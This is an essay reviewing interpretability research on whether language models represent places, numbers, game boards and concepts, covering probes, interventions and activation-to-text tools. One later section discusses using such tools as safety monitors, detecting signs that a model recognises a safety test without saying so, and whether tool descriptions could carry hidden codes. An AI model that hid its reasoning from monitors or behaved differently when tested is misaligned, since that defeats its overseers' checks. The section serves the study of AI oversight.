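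An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which Williams describes, comes closer to this. They found that a model answers questions about capitals partly by adding a certain vector (a list of numbers) to its activation. When they took the vector from the step that leads from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it as the model was about to produce "China", the model tended to produce "Beijing" instead. The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but when it worked, the answer was specific and appropriate. The result shows that the model uses a relation between its activations that corresponds to the relation between countries and capitals. However, the same relation also holds between the words in many sentences, so the experiment does not rule out the text explanation.

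### Othello

In the board game Othello, players take turns to place a disc, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in about 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only the lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, it chose a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time, even though a move's legality depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

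A non-linear probe classified each square as empty, black or white with an error of 1.7 per cent, while a probe that used only a weighted sum of the activations was wrong about a fifth of the time. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the non-linear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. If the network used this information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Compared with the legal moves on that board, its predictions were wrong about 2.68 squares on average before the intervention and 0.12 after it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network wasn't simply recalling a similar game.

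This is a much better result than those for colours and cities, because each intervention implied a particular set of moves, and the network made them. Li and colleagues had found real information about the board, but their labels didn't quite match how the network represents it. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a simple linear probe works after all if it looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network plays both sides, so a disc that belongs to the current player on one move belongs to the opponent on the next.

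A sceptic's claim that the network tracks only a pattern in lists of moves is true in a sense, but it is compatible with saying that the network tracks the board. The moves determine the board, and the pattern is so complicated that its shortest description is "the state of the board". The two kinds of claim do differ for cities, because how often two names occur together is distinct from how far apart the cities are.

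### Numbers and line lengths

Some of the best evidence from larger language models concerns numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized models represent a whole number partly by its size and partly by its position on four circles. Positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 7, 37 and 47 share a position. To add 37 and 48, a model can combine seven tenths of a turn on this circle with eight tenths. The total is one and a half turns, and the half-turn gives a last digit of 5.

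The researchers replaced the models' activations for numbers with artificial ones calculated from this description. These affected the answers nearly as much as real activations did, so the models use at least most of the structure the description captures. The periods suit decimal notation, and a civilisation that counted in twelves might well have produced models with different circles. Text has therefore shaped how the models represent numbers. But the structure helps them add correctly, and the correct sum of 37 and 48 doesn't depend on how often people have written it.

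*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, represents the length of a line of text. The researchers gave the model text with lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, the model must track how many characters the line already contains. Its activations for successive counts lie along a curve, with neighbouring counts close together. When the researchers replaced the pattern for one count with the pattern for another, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

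The result is good evidence that a large model can represent a quantity. But the length of a line is a property of the text, so the result doesn't show whether the model represents anything outside its input.

### Good performance without a coherent map

A model can perform well without having anything that deserves to be called a map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. By the usual standards, the networks had learned to navigate the city, since they almost always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than nine times out of ten.

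Vafa and colleagues then checked the networks for consistency. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, any directions that work for one should work for the other. The networks often failed this test. When the researchers drew the street map that the networks' directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist and roads that would have to pass over other roads. The errors affected performance when taxis had to detour. A network trained on the shortest routes completed nearly every ride, but only about two thirds when the researchers forced it to take an unexpected turn about once in a hundred steps. A network trained on random wandering did much better with such turns.

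They tested Othello networks in the same way. A network trained on random games passed, but one trained on championship games did not. Whether a network acquires a coherent model therefore depends a good deal on its training data, and Li and colleagues' result may not hold for networks trained on games played by people.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces fitted no sensible law of gravity, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned how orbits usually continue without learning how gravity produces them.

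These networks were small and narrowly trained, and a large chatbot may do better or worse. A map can also be incoherent and still be a map, as many medieval ones were. But the taxi experiment makes it harder to argue from a successful probe to a representation of the city, because the probe could find the taxi's position in a network whose map of the streets was incoherent.

### An experiment to separate the map from the text

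Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned language models on sentences giving the distances from an unnamed city, "City 50337", to known cities. The best models could then often say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, although no training sentence had identified it. Remembering which names occur together can't easily explain this, since the code name had never occurred with "Paris". But the researchers looked only at the models' answers, not at the activations that produced them.

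An experiment with invented towns could test both. Ashby and Denby are 5 kilometres apart on a straight road that runs from west to east. Barton is 3 kilometres from Ashby and 4 from Denby, while Corley is 4 from Ashby and 3 from Denby. These distances don't determine how far Barton is from Corley. The two towns are 5 kilometres apart if they lie on opposite sides of the road and 1.4 kilometres apart if they lie on the same side.

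The researcher writes two sets of training texts. Both give the five distances and put Barton north of the road. They differ only in the word that puts Corley to the south in one set and to the north in the other. Neither set mentions the distance between Barton and Corley, and each pair of town names occurs together as often in one set as in the other. She would need thousands of other groups of towns, some with all six distances, to give a network a chance to learn how distances fit together. She trains one network on each set and asks both how far it is from Barton to Corley. If one outputs 5 kilometres and the other 1.4, the difference can't come from how often the names occur together.

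She then uses the other groups of towns to find the direction in which activations for towns north of a road differ from those for towns south of it. In the network that puts Corley to the south, she moves Corley's activation north along this direction. If the network calculates with something like a map, its answer for the distance between Barton and Corley should fall from 5 to about 1.4, while its answers for Corley's distances from Ashby and Denby should stay at 4 and 3. Neither general damage to the network nor a change to a loose association between words would produce this pattern.

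If the network's rule gives the right distance for every new arrangement of towns, it has the same structure as the geometry, as in Othello, even if a sceptic describes it as a rule for turning some sentences into others. Because the towns are imaginary, the experiment could show that a network uses spatial structure, but not that any of its states is about a real place. Showing that would require real cities and a theory of content to explain what connects an activation with Paris.

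### Turning activations into sentences

Probes and planned interventions require a researcher to guess what to look for. Newer tools produce a description without such a guess, and there is now a practical demand for them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, towards research that can help with safety soon. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not think them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

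*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the best known of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. One receives an activation and writes a short description, and the other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the original texts. Further training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

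In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The tool's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words such as "carrot". They then rebuilt an activation from each version and used the difference between the two to alter the model's own activation. About half the time, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", usually choosing "mouse" or "house" instead. So the description had captured something that affected the rhyme, although the success rate suggests that it had captured the plan only in part.

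They also used the tool to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. There is no independent record of what a model took the situation to be, so they checked whether their measure of these signs changed when it should. In all six sets of tests, it rose when they added a vector associated with being in a test and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting test questions to look more like ordinary requests lowered it or left it unchanged. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects something related to being tested, but the researchers warn that the numbers are useful only for comparisons.

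The descriptions contain many false statements. They may quote sentences or name sources that aren't in the input. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own checks on Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. The researchers put more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

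*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from the summer of 2026, raises a more basic doubt. Its researchers built two versions of the tool for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After training, the ordinary version's reconstructions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, and the other version's accounted for 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6 per cent of the ordinary version's claims were plausible.

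So a description can be false and still be good enough to rebuild an activation, because a sentence can carry information other than its literal meaning. Two spies could agree that "my aunt has a cold" means that the bridge is open, and the message would get through even if neither had an aunt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in their own tool by paraphrasing its descriptions and translating them into French, and found that this did little harm to the reconstruction. The researchers who worked on Qwen suggest a simpler explanation, which is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and that word alone may provide most of the information the second model needs.

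Other tools are easier to check. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a model to write texts that strongly produce a given pattern of activation. A researcher can check each text by running it through the original model. If C also responded to passages about sunscreen, such a tool might reveal it. But the texts don't show what the model does with the activation. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect later processing, averaged over many positions in many texts, and uses this to list words for the concepts in the activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens. In the earlier version, noise from some positions corrupted the average. The new version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

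### Which claims the evidence supports

In one sense, a state represents X just by carrying information about X. In that sense, there is excellent evidence that Llama-2 represents places and dates, and modest evidence that language models represent similarities among colours.

The evidence that a model uses a state to keep track of X is best for the Othello board, numbers in simple addition and the length of a line. In each case, researchers replaced or altered the state and the network behaved as the proposed description predicted. The evidence is weaker for the location of cities, because the main intervention mostly showed that moving an activation the wrong way does harm, and nobody compared it with a change that followed word statistics. There is hardly any evidence that models use such a state for colours.

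The label used in place of X may also be wrong. "Black disc" seemed right until someone tried "my disc", and what is labelled "latitude" might likewise turn out to be some mixture of region, climate and the words that appear near city names. An intervention can rule out a rival label only where the two labels predict different behaviour. Claims about a whole domain, such as "the model has a map of Manhattan", also need evidence that its parts fit together, which a probe for single locations can't provide.

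A sentence from an activation-to-text tool is best treated as a hypothesis. Suppose the tool describes an activation C as "a tropical fruit with a hard shell". To test this, a researcher would have to show that changing C changes the model's answers about coconuts but not its answers about sunscreen, and that the answers about coconuts follow the facts where the facts differ from common usage.
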